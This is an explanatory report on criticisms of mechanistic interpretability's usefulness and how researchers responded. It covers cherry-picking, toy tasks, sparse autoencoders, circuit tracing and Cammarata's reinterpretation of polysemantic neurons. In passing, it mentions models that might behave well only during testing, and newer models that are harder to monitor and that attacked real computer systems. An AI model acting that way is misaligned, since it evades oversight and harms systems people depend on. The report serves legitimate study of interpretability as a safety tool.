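# Which charges about practical usefulness interpretability researchers conceded and which they contested

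## The charges and what counts as conceding one

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. These computations come from training rather than from code someone wrote line by line. Training adjusts the network's weights, its millions or billions of internal numbers, until the outputs are right, and leaves no readable account of how the network gets from input to output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's ambition as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

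Much of the motive for interpretability research is safety. A developer can test a model on many inputs and still miss the rare one where it fails, and a model that behaved well only during testing would pass every test. Someone who could read the model's internals might catch what the tests missed.

In 2022 and 2023, critics began to ask what interpretability research had delivered. Its papers were admired, but few engineers used anything from them. Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who worked on interpretability, listed specific charges in a February 2023 blog post, and the researchers he criticised have been responding to them ever since.

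### The working vocabulary

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A neuron is one position in such a list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that translates these lists into English, because people can't interpret the raw numbers.

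A feature is a concept or property that the network represents internally, for instance "this text is in French". A single neuron can respond to more than one feature. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly.

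A small model illustrates the idea. It compresses a list **x** of feature values into a shorter list **h** = W**x**, then estimates the original as **x′** = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the sum of aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where aᵢ is the importance of feature i. Five features can share two dimensions this way if they seldom occur together. When they do occur together, they interfere with one another, but the benefit of representing more features outweighs the resulting errors.

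A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. For example, researchers traced how some neurons in an image classifier detect edges from pixels and later neurons combine those edges into curves.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It converts a list of activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from the few nonzero entries. If training goes well, each entry in the long list corresponds to one feature. Given the activations from a sentence about a cat asleep on a car, an SAE with 16,000 entries might switch on a few dozen, including one for cats and another for cars. The method is still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included a new variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

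A linear probe is much simpler. An engineer collects, say, 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, records the model's activations **h** on each, and fits a weighted sum **w**·**h** + b that is high for the harmful ones. The probe measures only one direction in the activations.

A steering vector changes a model's activations along a direction, whereas a probe only reads from one. The engineer replaces the activation **h** with **h** + α**v** while the model runs, and α sets the strength and direction of the change. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes using steering on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was giving wrong answers to people who stated harmful intentions. The model answered all of a set of 129 two-choice questions correctly, but when a statement of harmful intent was attached to each, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Steering against a single refusal feature raised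 it to 93%.

A baseline is the simpler or standard method that a new tool has to beat on the same task. The choice of baseline can decide the verdict. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Had the two researchers reported only the keyword comparison, every number would have been accurate and most readers would have come away with the wrong idea of which detector to use. (Neurons need no labels, so an engineer who has none might still choose them.)

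How these terms are defined affects which field gets credit for a practical success. Bereska and Gavves put trained classifiers, and the deliberate manipulation of a model's representations, under "concept-based" interpretability, which they distinguish from the mechanistic kind. In a May 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Casper defined mechanistic interpretability more loosely, as roughly anything that helps explain a model's internals, and said that people, Casper included, use the term to mean whatever they want. If a company catches misuse with a linear probe, which is a kind of trained classifier, that could be a success for mechanistic interpretability under Casper's definition. Under Bereska and Gavves's, it is a success for a neighbouring field, and perhaps for the baseline that mechanistic tools were supposed to beat.

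### Casper's post

The post, *Critiques of Mechanistic Interpretability Work in AI Safety*, was the sixth of twelve in Casper's series, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. It criticized a line of research that started at the online journal Distill and continued at the AI company Anthropic, along with related agendas elsewhere. Casper thanked Chris Olah, the central figure in that research, and Neel Nanda, who had worked on several of the papers in question, for comments on the draft. Nanda had also corrected a misreading of one paper.

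Casper sorted the criticism into four types and claimed that at least one type applied to each paper on the list, though not every paper had all four.

*Cherrypicking results.* Casper objected to papers whose case consists of striking examples, though not to using such an example to help the reader's intuition. A 2017 article by Olah and colleagues on feature visualisation, which means generating an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, led with unusually clear pictures. Casper looked up ordinary ones in a public collection and found them far less clear. Circuits raised a similar worry, because a large network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks. A researcher who looks for a tidy one will probably find it, and the papers did not correct for how many places the researchers had looked.

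*Toy models and tasks.* The field's best-known results concerned curve detection, modular addition (addition on a clock face) in a one-layer model, and induction heads, components that continue a repeated passage by finding the last occurrence of the current word and copying what came after it. One study used a real language model, GPT-2 small. It examined sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives some milk to someone the model has to name. It found that the model collects the names, drops any that appears twice, and outputs the one left. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and Bob then gives somebody a present. Dropping repeated names doesn't single out Charlie there, but GPT-2 small still chose him. The study had explained the model's behaviour on the researchers' sentences but not its wider ability.

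Casper drew two further points from this. First, none of the papers explained why it used that task rather than another, which leaves room for researchers to pick tasks on which their methods happen to work. Second, if a person can guess the algorithm in advance, the job didn't need a neural network. People use networks for problems whose solutions they can't write down, so the dangerous failures of advanced systems are unlikely to have mechanisms that a researcher could have guessed. That last step seems a bit quick, because in the Haiku experiment a single feature accounted for most of the lost accuracy in a commercial model. Behaviour that matters can therefore depend largely on one feature at least sometimes, though one case doesn't show that dangerous behaviours will.

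One charge was that mechanistic interpretability did not scale, because human experts had produced its explanations slowly and by hand. In the AXRP interview, Casper divided the work into proposing a hypothesis about what the network computes and checking that hypothesis against the network. Researchers were making progress on checking, but proposing hypotheses resembles getting a computer to write a program from a specification or translate between programming languages, and both have been hard for decades. Researchers had avoided this difficult step by working on problems where the hypothesis was obvious. Casper concluded that automating the proposal of hypotheses was the only mechanistic work that the AI safety community should prioritise at the time.

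The charge of *failing to do useful things* was that the field, despite its prominence in AI safety, had not produced tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. Casper asked readers how impressed they would be to hear that circuit researchers had, among other things, debugged a model well enough to cut its errors sharply in a high-stakes setting, found hundreds of ways to fool an image classifier by pasting one picture onto another, and rediscovered trojans (hidden triggers planted in a network). Researchers using other methods had already done all of this, so a reader who would have been amazed was holding mechanistic work to a lower standard.

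Casper proposed benchmarks as the remedy, meaning shared tests for comparing tools. A good benchmark would measure whether a tool helps people predict how a model will handle new inputs, control the model by editing it, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same job. Casper had just co-written a benchmark of this type, based on planted trojans.

The post also includes a fair amount of praise. Casper called the research valuable and foundational to Casper's own thinking, and judged that all the papers discussed made a fairly compelling case for their proposed mechanisms. The work on curves and on modular addition left little doubt about how those networks operated. The GPT-2 study had good ablation tests, in which researchers disable a component and see what breaks. Part of Casper's complaint was that the researchers stopped too soon, when they could have gone on to debug something.

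Casper expected the reply that somebody has to find out what is going on inside these systems before building tools, and agreed with it. Casper thought exploratory work on toy models was good and should continue, but that it should not be most of what the field does, and that those who do it should label it as exploration and be able to explain plausibly how it leads to something practical. Speaking on AXRP, Casper gave three reasons for leaning towards engineering: powerful AI might arrive soon, a push towards engineering would make a lopsided field more balanced, and practical tests show whether a field is making progress, which exploration alone does not. Casper also criticized the lack of tools less harshly there, calling it more or less what one should expect from a young field.

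Casper anticipated a second reply, that interpretability might one day verify a model by proving that it would never do a certain thing. He was more dismissive of this one. Mathematicians and computer scientists had worked for years on formal guarantees for neural networks without bringing them into mainstream engineering use, and imperceptible changes to an input can still make a network behave in unexpected ways.

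### Four charges

Casper's headings overlap, and the last one contains two important complaints. This report sorts the criticism into four charges by what would count as an answer to each.

| Charge | Where it comes from in Casper's writing | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | "Cherrypicking results" | Examples chosen by a fixed rule or at random; checks that the method finds nothing where there is nothing to find |
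| Toy settings | "Toy models and tasks" and "A lack of scalability" | Explanations of large models on tasks that matter, without months of expert labour for each |
| Missing benchmarks | The call for rigorous evaluation, under "Failing to do useful things" | Shared tests with known right answers |
| Weak baselines | The demand for *competitive* tools, under the same heading | Comparison with the best simple method available |

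Toy tasks and hand labour sustain each other, because a small problem makes it feasible for a person to do the explaining. Casper stated the charge about baselines most clearly in an earlier post of the sequence, *EIS II*, through a parable based on a real failure, the Google image system that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Alice, a brilliant interpretability researcher, identifies the neurons involved and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. Another researcher edits the model accordingly, and it starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices how few Black people are in it, and suggests adding more, which mostly works. Casper concluded that an engineer should judge both approaches by the same standard, even though Alice's is more interesting.

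Together, the four charges amount to a general accusation of uselessness, but a field could fix all four and still produce nothing that anyone needs. Some critics took the general accusation further than Casper did. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), for example, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disputed nearly every proposed route from interpretability to safer AI.

### Who answered

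Anthropic's interpretability team, which carried on the Distill research, was the most direct target. Anthropic's *Research* page describes the team's job as studying how language models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety". For most of its history, the team aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

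Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on safety problems and measuring progress empirically.

The remaining researchers work at universities, non-profits and start-ups or on their own, and they don't share one position. At the company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues were still trying to understand networks neuron by neuron in November 2026, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Their colleagues on the paper include Nick Cammarata, whose curve-detection work was on Casper's list. Others rejected the charge of uselessness outright. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University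 site, gives counterexamples, such as the discovery of induction heads leading to better designs for a different family of language model.

People move and collaborate across these groups. Nanda had worked at Anthropic with Olah, was an independent researcher by the time of his February interview with AXRP (2023), and later joined Google DeepMind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Casper among its co-authors, who came from both companies and many independent organisations. It is usually safer to attribute a concession to a particular person or team than to "the field".

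### Four kinds of response

Suppose a critic says of some paper, "You showed only your twelve prettiest neurons." There are four things its authors might do.

- They can concede in words: "True, we chose them by eye." They may then go on choosing by eye.
- They can concede in practice. Their next paper shows a hundred neurons drawn at random, with or without any mention of the critic.
- They can contest the premise: "Those were neurons 1 to 12. We didn't choose anything."
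- They can contest the conclusion: "We did choose them, but we claimed only that such neurons exist, and for that one would do."

Real answers combine a concession in words, a concession in practice and a dispute about the conclusion. A researcher can admit that toy models are unrealistically simple, insist that a young science needs them, and meanwhile move to larger models. Concessions in practice matter most in judging whether criticism changed the research, and anyone can check them by looking at what later papers measured and compared. Concessions in words are still useful for learning when and why a researcher accepted a point.

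Disputes about the premise are often about definitions. Whether the field has "produced no useful tools", for example, depends a good deal on whether linear probes count as part of it. Disputes about the conclusion tend to be about how long to wait for results. A commenter under *EIS II* compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars on every measure except promise, and suggested treating new technologies gently. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue from December 2023 in which Nanda took part, one participant used the term "industrial policy" for the same idea of supporting promising work before it is competitive. Benchmark results alone could not refute this idea, because rejecting it also requires a view about how long the support should last.

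Concessions in practice are hard to identify because a team may do what its critics asked for unrelated reasons. Lindsey explained Anthropic's shift largely by the behavior of newer models, which were harder to monitor from outside because they solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Some had also attacked real computer systems, and people needed to know why. Little of that was being discussed in February 2023. The Google DeepMind team's commitment to empirical measures of progress is closer to Casper's argument that practical tests show whether a field is advancing. But the resemblance doesn't show that Casper persuaded the team, which could have learned the same lesson from a few years of disappointing results.

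## Cherry-picking: chosen examples and patterns found in noise

Critics used "cherry-picking" for several practices that mislead readers in different ways. A researcher who shows only the clearest neurons out of thousands makes the typical neuron seem easier to interpret than it is, even if everything in the paper is true. Similarly, testing a method on a task chosen because the method was likely to work there makes it seem more effective than it usually is. A researcher who searches thousands of neurons for a pattern, without allowing for the size of the search, may report a pattern that isn't there.

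A search through enough neurons can turn up convincing results by chance. Suppose someone looks for a "lying neuron" in a network with random weights, where there is nothing to find. They test each neuron on five true statements and five false ones, and each neuron has an even chance of firing on any of them. The probability that a given neuron fires on all five false statements and none of the true ones is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so a neuron that does this looks like strong evidence. But in a network of 10,000 neurons, about ten will pass the test perfectly (10,000/1,024 ≈ 9.8), and a paper could present any of them as a convincing example.

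Researchers have two standard remedies. One is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of neurons, which gives 0.000005, so a neuron must get 18 statements right rather than ten. The other is to test the ten neurons that passed on ten fresh statements. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing again, so most likely none will.

### The cat, the fox and the car

The most famous example in this dispute is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. In their 2017 article on feature visualisation, Olah and colleagues generated several images that each activated the neuron strongly, and these seemed to show cats, foxes and the fronts of cars.

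Casper thought the cars looked more like pool tables. He called the idea that the neuron had several meanings a great hypothesis, but said that a few pictures could not show that anyone understood the neuron completely. He thought it might be an "interpretability illusion", Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2021 term for a neuron that seems to represent one concept on one dataset and a different concept on another. He also worried that if papers routinely present their best cases, the field will favour methods that do well in the best case, whereas safety depends on average and worst-case performance.

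The same neuron reappeared in *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out the programme of studying circuits. By then it was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated things. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual reading, which is that cats and cars had no underlying feature in common, as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron just happened to respond to both.

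*Zoom In* also presented several circuits, which Casper criticized as the product of uncorrected searches through a network's many possible subnetworks. Casper added that finding a subnetwork that performs a task isn't much of a discovery. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that one can "train" a network just by deleting connections and keeping those that happen to perform the task.

*Zoom In* (2020) had already conceded much of this. It labelled its three main claims speculative, and Casper noted that it acknowledged cases in which this approach had produced explanations that failed to generalise. Polysemantic neurons were also a serious obstacle, since a circuit made of uninterpretable neurons is itself uninterpretable. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes this as a major limitation that people recognised at the time.

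The cat-and-car picture also has a decent defence. The 2017 article used it to suggest that single neurons may be the wrong unit for understanding a network. One example is enough to show that puzzling neurons exist, though not how common they are or what this one is doing.

The early work included more than striking pictures. In the Distill article *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata's team claimed that curve-detecting neurons had no meaningful secondary function. They classified images that activated the neurons both weakly and strongly, and concluded that any second function would have to be rare. This is a fair answer to the complaint about showing only the best images, but it doesn't address the choice of curves.

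A commenter under Segerie's 2023 essay criticized that weakness. The commenter wrote that what people explained was "extremely cherry picked" and that the explanations still performed worse than much smaller models would. According to the commenter, the curve-detector work had explained about half of the loss (the measure of a network's error that training reduces). This presumably refers to the team's later attempt to replace the learned curve detectors with handwritten ones.

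The commenter guessed that recovering half the improvement in loss meant capturing well under 10% of the information in the network, because the first improvements are the easiest to get. If every tenfold increase in a network's size reduced the loss by the same amount, going from 1 million weights to 10 billion would take four such steps, and half the improvement would arrive by 100 million weights, 1% of the final size. An explanation that recovers half the improvement may therefore capture only what a much smaller model learns. The commenter said that decent results on randomly selected parts of a model would be much better news, even if they took a lot of work.

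### Random samples, blind ratings and automated scores

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton, Batson and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a small one-layer language model. One feature, number 2663, seemed to represent God. The sentence that activated it most strongly came from the ancient historian Josephus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. The largest autoencoders used around 100,000 features to describe a layer of only 512 neurons, so a sceptic could reasonably ask how many of the other features were as easy to interpret.

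The team answered by publishing browsable pages for the features, including dull ones, and by having a rater score features and neurons without knowing which was which. The rater saw examples from across the range of activation strengths, since a feature's strongest examples can seem to share one meaning while its weaker ones are mixed. The rubric awarded up to 14 points for criteria such as how confident the rater was in an explanation and how well the examples fitted it. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

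This was a concession in practice, whatever prompted it. It was limited, since the rater was one of the authors and the model was tiny. But blinding prevented the rater from favouring the features, and sampling kept the team from choosing only the best examples.

Blind rating by hand is slow, so Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to explain neurons in GPT-2 and to test the explanations, in a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "references to Canada". Using only that explanation, a second copy predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each word of new text. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. A vague or wrong explanation leads to bad predictions, so it gets a low score however plausible it sounds.

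Because the procedure is automatic, the team could run it on every neuron, and the results were poor. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Someone choosing examples by eye could have drawn them all from those 5,203 and made the results look impressive.

### Circuit tracing and the one-in-four figure

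Scores for single features don't measure how the features work together. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which describes a method for tracing those interactions, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), a set of case studies. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others while the model answered one prompt.

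Building a graph starts with training a substitute for part of the model. In a language model, attention layers move information between words, and blocks called MLPs do much of the processing at each word. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the MLPs' outputs using a few active features from a dictionary. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the dictionary had 30 million features.

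The researchers then run the prompt and record everything. They fix the attention patterns at their values from that run and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The substitute then gives exactly the model's answer on this prompt, and one feature's direct effect on another can be calculated by simple multiplication. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, the arrow between them gets a strength of 2. The researchers work backwards from the answer, discard the weak arrows and group similar features by hand.

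The finished graph is a hypothesis about the real model, and the researchers test it by changing features in that model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku appeared to go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The replacement probably wouldn't have had that effect if the researchers had merely read the Texas step into the graph.

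The team also said that this method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledged that the published cases were successes and that even in those, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Casper had complained that readers of *Zoom In* couldn't tell how many failures lay behind each success, and here they could, at least roughly. The figure is still loose, because the prompts weren't a random sample of what people ask Claude and the researchers themselves decided what counted as satisfying. An error term can also hide the part of the computation that matters, which is one reason other researchers have devised stricter measures of whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

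### Dead salmon and random baselines

Random sampling protects against picking the best cases, but it doesn't help if the method finds patterns everywhere. Detecting that requires a null control, which means running the same analysis on something with no structure to find.

In a classic example of a pattern found in noise, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found 16 small regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The scan covered 8,064 regions, and the threshold allowed a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000, so they could expect about eight by chance. When they corrected for the number of comparisons, the apparent activity disappeared.

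*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from AI research, in which standard methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper argues that interpretability claims should meet the standards of statistical and causal inference, including testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. It also argues that AI researchers have a worse problem than the neuroscientists did. Correcting for multiple comparisons was enough to fix the salmon result, but recordings of a network's activity often fit more than one explanation. For example, if a network's two inputs are always 0 or 1, taking the smaller one always gives the same answer as multiplying them. Someone who sees only the inputs and the answer can't tell which the network does, however many examples they collect.

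As a null control for *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's team trained an autoencoder on a copy of their model with random weights. They got mostly features for single words, plus others they couldn't interpret. This suggested that the better features from the real model reflected something it had learned. But the check relied on human judgement, and automated scores were worse at separating real models from random ones. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on random language models could score about as well as those trained on real ones.

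Instead of randomizing the model's weights, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the real model and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. In each of its three baselines, that part was either the directions of the features or the pattern of when they switch on. On the usual tests, these baselines did almost as well as fully trained autoencoders.

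| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing (detecting a labelled property from a few features) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (changing a chosen fact or property through the features) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features the researchers had chosen, so that they could count how many each autoencoder found. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining around 71% of the variance. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the data that the reconstruction captures, so 71% would suggest that the autoencoders represented the data fairly well.

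These numbers are compatible because there are many ways to rebuild the same activations. Suppose the true features are "French", along the direction (1, 0), and "legal text", along (0, 1). A dictionary containing only (1, 1) and (1, −1) can rebuild a French text exactly, as half of one plus half of the other, and it can rebuild a legal text exactly too. The dictionary explains 100% of the variance but contains neither feature. Training discourages such solutions by rewarding the use of fewer entries, but apparently not strongly enough to prevent them.

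These results undermine citing a high interpretability score as evidence that a dictionary is right, since a dictionary built on random directions might have scored nearly the same. Korznikov and colleagues themselves drew this conclusion about the metrics, and offered the baselines for others to reuse. The results don't prove that the features people have found are imaginary. The parts of the baselines that weren't random could still learn from the model's activations, and the 7–9% figure applies to real models only if they resemble the artificial data.

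Experiments that intervene on a model can also mislead, though they seem safer than scores, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023. A common test is to copy the part of an activation that lies along one direction from one run into another. If the output changes as predicted, researchers conclude that the direction carries the information. For example, a direction **u** might record whether a name is John (−1) or Mary (+1), although no later part of the model uses it. A second direction, **w**, would strongly affect the answer but normally stays at 0. Copying along the diagonal between them, from a Mary run into a John run, moves **u** from −1 to 0 and **w** from 0 to 1. The answer changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model was using the diagonal direction. Makelov's team called such results illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in January 2024 that this definition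 would also cover explanations that everybody considers good, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated their directions. They disputed the conclusion but agreed that the examples had moved the field forward. A successful intervention is still good evidence, but it is better evidence if the researcher has also checked that the model uses the direction without the intervention.

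### Cammarata's reversal

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the cat-and-car neuron, along with the other famous evidence for superposition. He had moved to Goodfire by then, and presented the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis.

Nick Cammarata now says the neuron detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article in the Chinese technology press, describes how he reached this conclusion. InceptionV1's training pictures included many cats and dogs, so feature visualisation tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron responded to them. Cammarata's team kept the process closer to how real images activate the network, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. Fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats excited it, while balls,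 wheels and round faces suppressed it.

The second piece of evidence was a circuit from *Zoom In* in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons, storing it there for later layers to retrieve. Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team now thinks these neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and directly facing the camera, which both cars and dogs can be. Cammarata writes that nothing later in the network extracts the car signal from that combination. This was also the only such circuit he and Olah had shown, and he never saw another.

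Cammarata helped find an example that did much to persuade researchers that networks were tangled, and now says it was a mistake. This is about as direct a concession on cherry-picking as anyone in the field has made. Casper had doubted in 2023 that the pictures amounted to an understanding of the neuron, and by Cammarata's account he was right.

Cammarata claims that neurons grow by "recursive generalisation", adding meanings related to those they already have. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would call the neuron polysemantic.

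To test this against superposition, he retrained InceptionV1 with one layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. If a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features into each one, these ten should have been hard to interpret. According to Leiphone, all ten were interpretable and covered broader categories. One replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is better evidence than another reinterpreted picture because it tested a falsifiable prediction of the rival theory, though it covers only one early layer of one image model.

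For language models the main number comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audits considered each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what one counts as a single job and on how far down into weak activations one looks. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. (The 99% in Leiphone's headline refers to the last layer of modern image models. InceptionV1's original design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it.)

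With enough ingenuity, a person can connect almost any set of things. Leiphone illustrates recursive generalisation with a neuron that goes from yellow rapeseed flowers to round objects, to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone might be able to tell an equally good story about a random direction in the activations. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines, the right kind of comparison, in their November paper, which is the technical companion to the essay.

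Some support came from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

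Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reached a similar view of neurons but argued more theoretically that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. But she expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to, where the need for compression is greater. If so, researchers would still need tools to untangle the residual stream even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

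Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Some researchers were less impressed. MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and gathered reactions, which *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford, who also co-wrote the reply to Makelov, called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit working on AI safety theory, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

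Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be right. One can know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepted part of this, saying that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Two replies on the forum LessWrong addressed how far the claim extends. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but noted that the purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations. Neurons that look tidy on one collection of text may look less tidy in those situations.

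Tigges and colleagues had found that, in one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons on each word (about 7.8%) raised the loss by just 2.9%. The other reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed per word rose, and was about twenty times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Even if all those neurons are legible, anyone explaining a single word of a large model's output has far more of them to read.

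## Toy settings: small models, simple tasks and human labour

Critics used "toy" for two different things. A model can be tiny compared with the ones people use, and a task can be so simple that a programmer could write out the solution in a few lines. The one-layer network that does modular addition is a toy in both senses. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a real if small language model, but researchers studied it on a simple task. Moving to a bigger model answers only the complaint about size, and Casper's main argument was about tasks. It has four steps:

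1. People use neural networks for problems whose solutions they can't write down as a program.
2. Dangerous failures of advanced systems will therefore have mechanisms that nobody could have guessed.
3. In the field's best-known results, researchers could guess the mechanism before they started.
4. Those successes are therefore weak evidence that the same methods would find a dangerous mechanism.

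The argument seems weakest between its first and second steps, as the refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested. The third step is a factual claim about particular papers. Casper's separate charge about scalability builds on that third step, since larger networks would need far more guesses.

### The indirect-object circuit

The sentences about Mary and John come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small has to supply the indirect object, Mary. Casper complained that papers like this one didn't justify their choice of task. The team did give a reason, but part of it was that the task has an algorithm people can understand, and Casper objected to choosing tasks on that basis.

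The team generated sentences from 15 templates, and across 100,000 of them the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. To measure how strong this preference was, they subtracted the model's score for John from its score for Mary. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference that size makes Mary about 35 times (e^3.56) as likely as John.

GPT-2 small's attention layers have 144 attention heads between them. To find the ones that mattered, the researchers ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with what it produces when the sentence has three unrelated names. If the preference for Mary dropped, that head had been carrying useful information. They started at the output and worked backwards, and found three main groups:

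- *Duplicate-token heads* detect that John has appeared before, and record where.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S for "subject") bring that information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group's attention away from John.
- *Name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit had 26 heads, including those in four supporting groups. Most heads matter only at certain words, so the circuit made up just 1.1% of all combinations of head and word position.

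The team then looked for flaws in their own explanation. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, and the circuit alone kept 87% of the preference for Mary. But when they disabled all the name-mover heads, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The researchers added these backup heads to the circuit and devised a harder test to see what else they had missed. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two behaved alike when the removed heads were a random set or a whole group. But when an algorithm searched for the most damaging set, their preferences differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original preference of 3.56.

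The experiments also didn't examine the MLPs in detail. Disabling any one MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all the MLPs after the first destroyed the ability, and the team didn't explain why.

Casper's claim that researchers could guess the mechanism is about half right in this case. Anyone could have guessed that the model drops the repeated name, but the circuit also contained backup heads and heads that push against the correct answer, which had not been guessed.

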